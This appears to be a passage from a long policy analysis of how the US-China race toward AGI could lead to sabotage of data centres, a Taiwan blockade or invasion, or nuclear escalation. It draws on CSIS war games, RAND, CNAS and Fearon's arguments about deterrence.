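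They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has yet tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it would surely send more jets if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

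Vague lines can deter, but these examples involve actions against another country, and a country that orders a cyberattack knows it is doing so. An American company could cross the line between AI-assisted and autonomous research during an ordinary week's work, without the White House noticing. Chinese officials would have to judge from outside the company whether the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is still assistance or the start of recursive self-improvement.

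Delaney argues, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, that early sabotage can show where the line is even if no one agreed on it beforehand. China would begin with something milder than missiles, and a minor cyberattack would leave time to negotiate. But Washington would have to read the attack correctly. Hackers probe American companies all the time, so Washington might mistake one more intrusion for theft, or for preparation for war over Taiwan.

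### Digging in and spreading out

A country could try to protect its AI projects by burying its largest data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would be ruinously slow and expensive. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and insiders could still get in, and a rival might attack during construction. Delaney mentions the possibility of spreading a training run over many sites instead. He thinks computing is now very centralised and fairly easy to disrupt, but that defences could improve with time and money.

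The cost of a bunker looks less prohibitive than it did in March 2025, given how much the largest American companies now spend on AI in a year. Time is probably the stronger constraint, since a lab that waited several extra years for a bunker would lose the race to a competitor that didn't.

An attacker could also do lasting damage without destroying anything. Delaney points out that if China hid malicious code in an American model, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might not dare to use that model in its armed forces. Doubt alone could therefore delay a decisive advantage, which depends on military use of AI.

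Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that neither side will fortify its AI projects, which contradicts RAND's advice to disperse and harden data centres. RAND's approach is better for a country that already has such defences. But building them is dangerous, because a rival that sees construction start knows its chance to interfere is running out.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which fortifies its AI projects and refuses to talk would confirm its hostile intentions, but fortification is an ambiguous signal because labs also have to protect themselves from criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself asks governments to keep powerful models out of the hands of terrorists. Security that stops a terrorist group but lets in the Chinese intelligence services may be possible, but no security chief would try to build it.

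### Retaliation

China's strongest reason not to attack is that the United States would probably hit back. Delaney expects even a limited strike to look larger than China intended, because AI data centres are closely tied to the rest of the American economy and to military power. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and his colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

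Hendrycks and Khoja reverse that charge, arguing that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is a proportionate act of self-defence. They expect international norms to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms might well change, but both governments would have to accept the new norm before the crisis, and an American public that thinks of data centres as places that run chatbots would see a Chinese missile strike on one as an attack on the country.

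Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison supports their critics more. Attacks on Iran have not ended the programme, even though Iran has no nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, China would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear weapons and, in all likelihood, better AI than its own.

Iran itself may have set a closer precedent when it reportedly attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Such an attack would suggest that armed forces now regard commercial data centres as targets. It is much weaker evidence of what one nuclear power would dare to do to another, because the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons and no site there was about to give anyone a decisive lead in AI.

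Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that preparing them against a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's ordinary job. China could plausibly use them to try to slow an American lab even if it didn't believe in superintelligence. The forecast is therefore believable for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Unless a war over Taiwan had already begun, China's leaders would launch a missile strike on American soil only if they were certain of disaster and confident that they could control the escalation. Delaney thinks that attacks on American AI would seem much less outlandish during such a war.

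### If America attacked first

In the discussion so far, China is the attacker because the United States is ahead. Delaney says the same reasoning would apply if their positions were reversed, and RAND's study of preventive attack found that the country with an AGI monopoly would be the more likely attacker.

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS shows how far public American planning has gone. It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. Two of the nine recommendations in the summary concern action against a Chinese breakthrough. Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the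 technology if China develops it first. None of the nine recommends a military strike. Others recommend talks with China about AI and better ways to track progress toward AGI.

According to Huaqiao, which drew on Hong Kong reporting, the report lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including strikes on the data centres used to train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China develops it. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also admitted that for decades American agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets.

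The claim then became stronger as others repeated it. Wilkins wrote in a headline that Stokes thought it was time to "consider" strikes. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, dropped even that qualification. Stokes's published recommendations go no further than studying the option, but readers in Beijing are more likely to have seen the OECD's version.

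The case for planning is that leaders make worse decisions when they have to improvise. Some players in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe leaned toward aggression, and an official with the same leaning might be slower to suggest a strike after working through its consequences. But a written plan also gives an alarmed president a ready option, and Chinese officials who heard of it would have a new reason to make their own plans.

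An American attack makes little sense today, because China is still behind in both models and chips, and Washington has much less risky tools, such as export controls. An attack would be more tempting in Stokes's third phase, if the United States had AGI and China was about to get it. It would also be more tempting if China made a sudden breakthrough in robotics, a possibility that Huaqiao says the report raises.

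Even then, the United States would be putting more computing power at risk than it destroyed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, so if each country knocked out the other's site, the United States would lose far more computing power than China. It would also have more left, but a country that leads because of its data centres has an interest in keeping attacks on them rare.

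## Blockade, missile attack or invasion of Taiwan

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States, because most of the chips come from Taiwan, about 130 kilometres off the Chinese coast. China could inspect ships with its coast guard, blockade the island with its navy, fire missiles at the chip factories, or invade.

| Course | AI chip supply | How fast | Can China undo it? | Cost to China |
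|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Little change while cargo planes fly | Weeks or months, through fuel shortages | Yes, within days | Low, unless someone shoots |
| Blockade | Falls to almost nothing | About nine weeks, or at once if planes stop | Mostly, but factories need months to restart | Deaths from hundreds to many thousands |
| Missile attack on factories | Stops | Hours | No, rebuilding takes years | Probable war, with no control of the island |
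| Invasion | Stops | Days | No | Heavy losses, and perhaps the party's hold on power |

### Quarantine

In a quarantine, Chinese officials would stop and inspect ships as if Taiwan were a Chinese port. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, rates this as more feasible than a blockade or an invasion, and more likely in the near term. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is legally an act of war and a quarantine is not. Because Beijing claims Taiwan, it could describe almost anything it did there as law enforcement. Swift suggested that it might cite breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips.

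China has already begun to practise controlling shipping near Taiwan. The Jamestown Foundation describes coast guard and patrol vessels east of the island broadcasting instructions to merchant ships and fishing boats and demanding information about their voyages.

Inspecting ships would barely affect AI chip exports directly, because the chips leave by air. If each top-end processor weighed a quarter of a kilogram with its packing, the roughly 4 million that American companies received in 2025 would fill about ten large cargo planes. But chip factories need electricity, and most of Taiwan's fuel arrives by sea. Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery, in a report quoted by Fox News, estimate that an "energy quarantine" could halve the island's power generation within weeks. The government would then have to choose between supplying power to hospitals and to chipmakers.

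Beijing could call off a quarantine without admitting defeat. U.S. military intervention would also be uncertain, since only 13% of the American experts CSIS surveyed were "completely confident" that it would happen. The main harm might be to trade. Roughly half of the world's container ships use the Taiwan Strait, and analysts told Fox News that drills and inspections alone could drive away insurers and shipping companies, including some that serve Chinese ports.

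### Blockade

A blockade would use military force to stop ships. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), a CSIS report, estimates what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan by sea. Natural gas would run out in about ten days. By the third week, electricity would be down to 73% of normal, but the government would ration electricity to other users to keep the chip factories running. Coal would run out by the ninth week, leaving 24% of normal electricity, and chip production would almost stop, along with the rest of manufacturing.

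If Taiwan had stored two more weeks of fuel and planned its rationing, chip production would fall to half in week 12, and most of the economy would shut down by week 18. If it had closed its nuclear plant and replaced much of its coal with gas, the shutdown would come in week 7.

The model assumes that planes can still carry chips out and bring in the hazardous chemicals and gases the factories use. If China closed the airspace, exports would stop the same day.

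A total blockade of Taiwan lasting 20 weeks would risk a major war but delay the growth of American computing power by only six to eight months. This estimate assumes that the factories would need 13 weeks after the blockade to deliver again, since a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to process. If air freight stayed open until the power failed, American companies would lose about 25 weeks of output, or 1.9 million chips. If the airspace were closed from the start, they would lose 33 weeks.

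The Irish Times' *War games around Taiwan* (2026) describes another option, a "blockade by fire", which could cut off the island's supplies with less disruption to other countries. CSIS warns that a blockade might not make Taiwan give in, in which case Beijing might have to escalate to an invasion.

### Missile attack

Missiles could stop production within hours, and the damage would last much longer than a blockade's. Building a factory takes two to three years, and TSMC would also have to wait for machines. ASML sold 44 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to all its customers in 2024, probably less than half the number TSMC runs in Taiwan.

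It would be a strange way to start a war, because it would leave Taiwan's forces and nearby American forces intact while giving Washington a strong reason to intervene militarily.

China could get a similar result by bombing the power grid, as it did in some of CSIS's games. In one, American forces fought only near Taiwan, and the island's electricity fell to zero in week 5 and never rose above 10% of normal after that. Cargo deliveries were back to normal by week 11, but Taiwan couldn't use the fuel. When CSIS replayed the game with a grid that was harder to damage and quicker to repair, average electricity production rose from about 10% of normal to about 75%. Better protection for substations would therefore help keep American AI companies supplied with chips.

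### Invasion

An invasion would stop Taiwan's chip factories within days, as airports closed and engineers took shelter. It is also the only option that could give Beijing control of the island by force.

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports 24 war games of a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan. In most of them, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and Taiwan's economy was devastated. China also lost heavily, and CSIS thought a failed invasion might destabilise Communist Party rule.

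### CSIS's 26 blockade games

CSIS's later games, in *Lights Out?*, all begin in 2028 after China has decided on a blockade. In 21 of them, CSIS staff fixed how far each side could go and played 20 weeks of conflict. These four show how the number of deaths rises with escalation:

| Game | Deaths: Taiwan and its partners | Deaths: China | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's coast guard boards ships, Taiwan holds back | 0 | 0 | 13% of ships get through |
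| Chinese submarines and mines, Taiwan fights alone | 2,256 | 206 | Electricity meets a third of demand by week 10 |
| American and Chinese forces fight, but only near Taiwan | About 3,700 | About 2,700 | Economy back to normal by week 13 |
| Full conventional war | 20,529 | 13,515 | Cargo recovers after a month, electricity doesn't |

These figures are based on the crews of lost ships and aircraft and leave out deaths on land. The first row suggests that China would lose little by having its coast guard board ships, but that depends on Taiwan not shooting. When Taiwan's navy and air force shot back, they destroyed hundreds of Chinese coast guard and militia vessels in a few weeks, and conditions on the island were normal again by week 14. China would then have had to give up or send its navy.

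In the other five games, the players decided how far to escalate. About 50 outside experts took part, including retired generals and former defence officials. Most teams were reluctant to escalate. They answered each move with a small one meant as a signal, but the other side often misread it unless a message accompanied it. Two of the five games reached full conventional war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam.

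Negotiation did more than fighting to end the games. In one game, China and Japan agreed to escort merchant ships to Taiwan together, and only about 500 people died. In another, China offered to lift the blockade if Taiwan's president resigned and American forces left the island, but time ran out before the teams reached a settlement. In a third, the United States refused to escort convoys and seized Chinese shipping at distant straits such as Malacca, leaving Taiwan and China in a contest of endurance. Taiwanese citizens who played for Taiwan refused to discuss any concessions.

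The games can show how a blockade could escalate, but not how often it would. No one from China played, the rules excluded nuclear weapons, and each free-play game covered only three to five weeks. Even if the five games were a random sample of real crises, two escalations in five games would be consistent with a true rate from 5% to 85%. The death tolls are also uncertain. For the bloodiest free-play game, the report gives about 24,000 deaths in one place and 13,000 in another.

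These games also cover little about AI. The model treats chip production as just another use of electricity, and the Chinese teams wanted to change Taiwan's status, not to slow American labs. RAND's exercises, which Predd and colleagues describe, start with an AI crisis but focus on American decisions. Neither set of exercises tests whether a Chinese government frightened by AI would act differently over Taiwan. Taiwan's own planning is about survival. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes an exercise in which more than 370 officials had to cope with a blockade, an earthquake, sabotage and a run on the banks, followed by an invasion.

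### Could China run captured factories?

Even if Chinese troops captured TSMC's factories undamaged, production would probably stop. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

EUV machines need spare parts and service from ASML, many of the purest chemicals come from Japan, and most chip-design software is American. Nvidia and Apple would not send new designs to a factory under Chinese occupation. The factory would also need experienced engineers to stay and cooperate, and it would need steady power, since a brief failure can ruin wafers that are weeks into production. Defense Priorities adds that the process requires precise conditions and that substitutes are not quickly available.

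*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) opens with the idea that a Dutch lithography machine might deter a war over Taiwan. It could deter a government that wanted the chips for itself, but if Beijing only wanted to keep them from the Americans, it wouldn't care whether the machines still worked after a war.

The same problem affects proposals to disable the factories deliberately. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested, in the U.S. Army War College's journal, that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Taiwan's defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded to similar talk in Washington by saying that his armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the factories. It may be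 possible to disable them without destroying them, as Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could switch off the EUV machines remotely.

Supporters of disabling the factories can argue that even idle ones would be valuable to China. Its engineers could take the EUV machines apart and learn from them, which might help SMIC within some years. Remote shutdown would not prevent this, but destroying the machines would. But a public threat to wreck Taiwan's most important industry would anger the Taiwanese, whom the United States hopes will resist. If China's goal were to deny others the chips, the threat would also assure it of that result. Quiet preparations to remove key parts and evacuate willing engineers would protect most of the secrets with fewer of these drawbacks.

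China might also take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* explores this possibility in a scenario that begins in August 2027, after years of growing pressure. If a frightened government in Taipei made a deal, the engineers might stay at work, and foreign suppliers would have to decide whether to cut off factories that the world still needed.

### Japan, the Philippines and other allies

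Japan matters most, because it has the closest large American bases and the best ports for moving cargo onto ships willing to run a blockade. In one CSIS wargame, Japan allowed only support flights, so cargo had to go through Guam and Australia, and 32% fewer ships reached Taiwan.

China therefore has to choose whether to attack the bases in Japan, and either choice could hurt it. When it spared them in the war games while American forces attacked the Chinese coast, its navy was effectively destroyed within five weeks. When it struck them, it destroyed many American aircraft on the ground, but in one free-play game the attack also brought Japan into the war. Cancian describes a different role for Japan in each of the five free-play games, from neutrality with sanctions to fighting alongside the Americans. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, infuriated Beijing by saying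 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law allows its forces to fight.

The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and lets American forces use nine of its bases. Its northernmost islands are less than 200 kilometres from Taiwan, beside a channel that Chinese submarines use to reach the Pacific. American missiles and aircraft there could make the channel dangerous for China, so the bases would be targets. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in August 2025 that his country could not stay out of a war over Taiwan.

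Allies would find it harder to unite against a quarantine or a mild blockade. At the CSIS event, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities pointed out that sending ships on a longer route is not an existential threat to most countries, and that Australia is far away. South Korea would be especially reluctant to provoke China, yet its firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips. A war that spread to Korea could therefore halt AI chip production even in Arizona. European governments also worry about a second crisis closer to home. *Navigating a Two-Theater Contingency* (Jerzewski, 2026) draws lessons from a table-top exercise on that problem.

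### The economic cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated in February that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. According to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, the same study puts the loss at 40% of output in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States.

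Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a lower estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group, which expects industries that use Taiwan's chips to lose about $1.6 trillion in a year-long blockade. Rhodium calls this estimate conservative. It covers only those industries, whereas Bloomberg's covers the whole economy in a war.

These models describe something that has never happened, but this year's closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war offers a smaller comparison. The closure led the International Monetary Fund to warn of a possible global recession, and Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) forecasts that a crisis over Taiwan would be much worse.

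On Bloomberg's figures, China would lose roughly $2 trillion in a year, about three times the AI spending that the four largest American technology companies announced for 2026. Delaying American AI would justify that cost by itself only if Beijing valued the delay very highly.

### Cause, timing or pretext?

Most accounts of why China might attack Taiwan don't mention AI. The March threat assessment from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), as quoted by Focus Taiwan, lists the Chinese army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention among the factors in Beijing's decision. CSIS's scenario suggests that China might attack because of a long-held plan, pressure at home or a provocation by Taiwan.

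If China acted against Taiwan because of AI, its first moves would probably show it. To cut off American labs' supply of chips, China would target airports, power stations and factories. If it inspected ships but let cargo planes leave, it would be putting political pressure on Taiwan.

AI could more plausibly affect the timing, since the U.S. will probably depend on Taiwan for chip packaging until about 2029. In December 2026, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, warned that China could "launch something major" after the 2028 elections there, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026). He added that the threat might be delayed. If China did act in 2028, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was reacting to the election result or to American AI.

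AI would be a weak pretext for moving against Taiwan, because Chinese leaders can already appeal to national unity, which their public understands far better than superintelligence. China could still use chip exports as a legal excuse for a quarantine, as Swift suggested.

AI might do more to bring the United States into a war over Taiwan than to make China start one. The more American companies depend on Taiwan's chips, the harder it becomes for a U.S. president to stay out. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns against letting the chips draw the country into a war.

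### How likely is a conflict?

The Pentagon and the U.S. intelligence agencies have given largely compatible assessments of the threat to Taiwan, the first about China's military preparations and the second about its plans. In December 2025, the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, if necessary by "brute force", according to Air Force Times. Three months later, the intelligence agencies judged that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes them as saying that Chinese officials recognise an invasion would carry "a high risk of failure". The agencies' judgement about 2027 covers only an invasion, so it doesn't rule out a quarantine.

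The evidence on whether China's military could succeed against Taiwan is mixed. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, lists civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, dozens of hardened air bases and a growing missile force. Bonzo (2026), in *Los límites del poder militar de China*, reports that Dennis Blair, a former U.S. director of national intelligence, doubts an invasion could succeed in the short term because of China's weak logistics and the allies' technology. Purges have also removed many of China's senior commanders, and in January 2026 Beijing put Zhang Youxia, its highest-ranking general, under investigation.

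On 5 December 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that China was growing more confident that it could take Taiwan. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports his figures for the previous 18 months: more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles. Paparo declined to treat 2027 as a deadline. He also denied that the war with Iran had made China harder to deter, saying that the United States had kept most of its anti-ship weapons.

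None of these officials put a probability on war, but experts have ranked the options. In a 2023 CSIS survey, American and Taiwanese specialists thought a violent blockade slightly more likely than an invasion over the next five years. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* (2025), which reports Australian war games, predicts that Xi would prefer steady coercion and, if he wanted faster results, something short of war such as a coast guard quarantine. Coercion short of war would affect American AI the least, as long as flights from Taiwan continued and the island had enough fuel.

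## How military AI could turn a crisis into a nuclear one

CSIS left nuclear weapons out of its blockade games, but either the United States or China might use them in a war over Taiwan. AI could add to that risk by helping one country find, intercept or disable the other's nuclear forces. It could also speed up a crisis and make it more confusing, which could cause it to turn nuclear even if neither government wanted that.

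The threat to nuclear forces also matters for the claim's first premise. To hold a decisive lead over China, the United States would need a way to escape Chinese retaliation. If China's leaders are confident that their weapons would survive whatever American AGI could do, they have much less reason to fear coming second.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A second-strike capability depends on enough weapons surviving an attack. Nuclear powers protect their weapons by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos and dispersing bombers.

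In his 2025 essay for the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon argued that AGI would not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the cities behind them. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a weak country can deter a strong one. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

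Fearon compares the older conflicts to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. On this argument, even if AGI made the United States much richer and its army much better, Washington still couldn't safely dictate terms to China on something as important to Beijing as Taiwan.

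To change that, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 10 | 1 in 29,000 |
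| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Against 200 weapons, an attacker that is 95% effective against each one would still leave about ten for retaliation. Even at 99.9%, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. The defender can also build more weapons. With 600, an attacker that is 99% effective would leave six on average, and its chance of destroying them all would fall from 13% to 0.2%.

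In reality, the outcomes for different weapons would not be independent. An unnoticed flaw in the attacker's sensors might let dozens of weapons survive, while a single cyberattack that cut off the network carrying launch orders might leave the defender unable to use any of them.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could help an attacker combine data from satellites, radar and underwater sensors faster than human analysts can. Some Chinese analysts think cheap underwater drones could monitor the narrow passages that missile submarines use and then follow the submarines, according to *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. Others doubt that any navy could deploy enough drones to cover the open ocean.

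China would have more to fear from submarine tracking than the United States would. It has six missile submarines to America's 14, and a Chinese scholar cited by the article considers them inferior to those of the other nuclear powers. If a rival could follow any given submarine 90% of the time, it would be following both of two submarines 81% of the time, but all of ten only 35% of the time.

Fearon replies that the attacker has to find everything at the same moment, while the defender has many ways to make that harder. It can add decoys, keep bombers in the air, store spare weapons underground, or move its submarines to a large lake, such as Qinghai in China, where enemy ships can't follow. Commanders could also choose routes by tossing a coin, and no intelligence can predict the result without information it can't get. Edward Geist, whose research Fearon draws on, argues that combining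 sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer.

Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power, either. It would have to succeed the first time, with thousands of parts that have never operated together, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day. AGI might estimate the odds of success, but a president would have little basis for trusting the estimate.

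### Missile defence

An attacker might hope to shoot down any missiles it failed to destroy on the ground. If 5% of 200 weapons survived and defences stopped 90% of those, one would get through on average, and there would be a 63% chance of at least one nuclear explosion. No country has a defence that reliable against a large missile attack.

A country facing the robot-built interceptors that Aschenbrenner imagines can still respond by building more missiles and adding decoys, which are much cheaper. It can use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight, or put warheads into a partial orbit and change their course unpredictably. It can also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a sufficiently desperate government could hide small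 nuclear devices in its rival's territory in advance, using the same routes as drug smugglers.

These measures would probably preserve deterrence, but some are alarming in themselves. If American police found a Chinese bomb in a container in Los Angeles, the discovery could start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. Fearon also mentions programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact with their operators. This would keep hackers out, but nobody could call the missiles back. American AGI could therefore leave both countries less safe without giving the United States a usable advantage.

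### Attacks on command systems

A country's nuclear command system includes its warning sensors, its communications and the people who pass on orders. Chinese analysts cited by China Brief worry that AI agents could search this system for weaknesses, and that malicious software could rewrite itself to avoid detection. They cite the Bush and Obama administrations' attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks as an example of what China might face.

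Fearon suggests keeping nuclear systems strictly separate from outside networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that damage from an attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons before their operators regained control. Chinese analysts recommend spare networks and a layout that is harder to map. AI could also help defenders find weaknesses before an enemy does.

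Fearon has no answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash or blackmail people in the chain of command, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. Without that ability, an attack on command systems would be an enormous gamble. Even if American planners were 80% sure that they could stop China's forces from launching, they would still run a 20% risk of facing all of them.

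A defender can count its submarines but can't be certain that nobody has broken into its networks. A Chinese officer who found hostile code in a launch system during a crisis could not tell whether it was there for ordinary spying or to begin an attack.

### Deterrence when leaders doubt it

Two other contributors to the collection are more worried than Fearon. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if the strike would not have worked. Miles Brundage warns that a government that expected to lose its deterrent soon might feel an "imperative to strike first".

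Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he accepts that each side's fear of the other could be dangerous in a severe crisis. Suppose two countries have 200 weapons each, and either could destroy 95% of the other's by attacking first. A leader who attacks first will be hit by about ten weapons, while one who waits will be hit by 200 if the enemy attacks and by none otherwise. If leaders count only the weapons that hit their own country, attacking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 5%. If a first strike could destroy only half the enemy's weapons, that threshold would be 50%.

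Better targeting can therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it makes a disarming strike possible. But the calculation overstates the temptation to strike first, because the first few explosions do the most harm. If ten weapons would do half as much harm as 200, the threshold goes back up to 50%. Most leaders would also try almost anything else before accepting the destruction of ten cities.

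Fearon argues convincingly that AGI would not soon let Washington ignore China's nuclear weapons, but his argument is less reassuring about the years before any such shift. Submarines and silos take years to build, while a better way of analysing sensor data might take months to develop. China would be most exposed if American tracking improved suddenly and Beijing overestimated the improvement. However, the new American capability would have to work through existing satellites and missiles, which limits how sudden the change could be.

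### What Chinese experts write

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a review of Chinese writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports that Chinese analysts worry American AI could locate China's land- and sea-based launchers for precise long-range strikes, conventional or nuclear. The analysts also expect AI to improve American missile defence. A *PLA Daily* article cited in China Brief warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and give one side "unilaterally assured destruction". Sceptics reply that the drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened silos and can't fly far enough to hunt for mobile launchers in remote mountains.

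Despite these worries, Yuan found that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear deterrence will remain stable. They expect nuclear powers to protect their forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them, which is largely Fearon's argument. If China's leaders agree, they have less reason to treat American AGI as a threat to their survival. Neither review can show whether the leaders agree, and Yuan found very little public information about how China uses AI in its own nuclear forces.

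China is expanding its nuclear forces quickly. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 warheads in 2024. Chinese experts cite AI as one reason to improve the arsenal. A 2025 article from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, cited by China Brief, argued that American use of AI in nuclear command systems would push China to make its forces more mobile and better able to penetrate defences.

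AI is unlikely to be the main cause of China's nuclear build-up, which was under way before ChatGPT was released. Chinese scholars were already writing in 2018 and 2019 that precise conventional weapons threatened the country's nuclear forces. But AI gives Beijing another reason to continue, and as China adds missiles, the Pentagon has more reason to get better at finding them.

China's change in launch posture may be more dangerous than its larger arsenal. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that intends only to retaliate can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened. But the Pentagon believes that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. This would protect weapons that an attacker could otherwise destroy on the ground, but if China launched on a false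 warning, it would break its promise by mistake.

### How a crisis could become nuclear

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. After officials confirm the warning and reach the president or Xi, perhaps ten minutes remain for a decision. Chinese experts hope AI can give leaders more time to decide by screening sensor data faster and separating real attacks from false alarms. They also fear that faster weapons and cyberattacks will use up the time it saves.

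In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. A more accurate system might have raised no alarm that night, but its accuracy would also make people less willing to doubt it. Suppose a country's leaders get ten false alarms in some period and believe one in ten. If AI screening cuts false alarms tenfold, to one, but the leaders now believe half of all alarms, the expected number of false alarms they believe only halves, from one to 0.5.

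A government might also delegate some decisions because it fears losing the chance to make them. If a cyberattack could cut leaders off from their forces, one remedy is to let those forces act without new orders. Delegation can also help in bargaining, as in the game of chicken, where being unable to stop is an advantage. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader might find that credibility attractive despite the risk of something going wrong.

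AI systems also need training data, and nobody has data on a nuclear war. Chinese authors warn that models trained on so few relevant examples could fail in the situations for which armies want them. An enemy could exploit this by changing the appearance of its mobile launchers or corrupting the training data, so that a model misclassifies its inputs. Chinese experts also worry about deepfakes. A forged recording of a Chinese general ordering an attack might reach American intelligence through a source that analysts trust, and in a crisis they might have only minutes to check it.

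Accidents become more dangerous when the other side can't tell that they are accidents. If a software error caused an American drone to sink a Chinese patrol ship near Taiwan, Washington would call it an accident, but it would also say that if the attack had been deliberate. Yuan notes that Chinese analysts think AI makes this problem especially bad, because neither side can see how the other's systems make decisions or predict what they will do.

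A conventional war would most plausibly turn nuclear through attacks on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A base may hold both kinds of missiles, and the same satellites and communication lines may serve both. Strategists call this entanglement. If American missiles destroyed a command centre on the Chinese mainland to stop attacks on American ships, Chinese leaders might think the United States had begun to disarm them, and that they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. American leaders could misread a Chinese attack in the same way, since Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan includes early strikes on American satellites that serve both kinds of forces.

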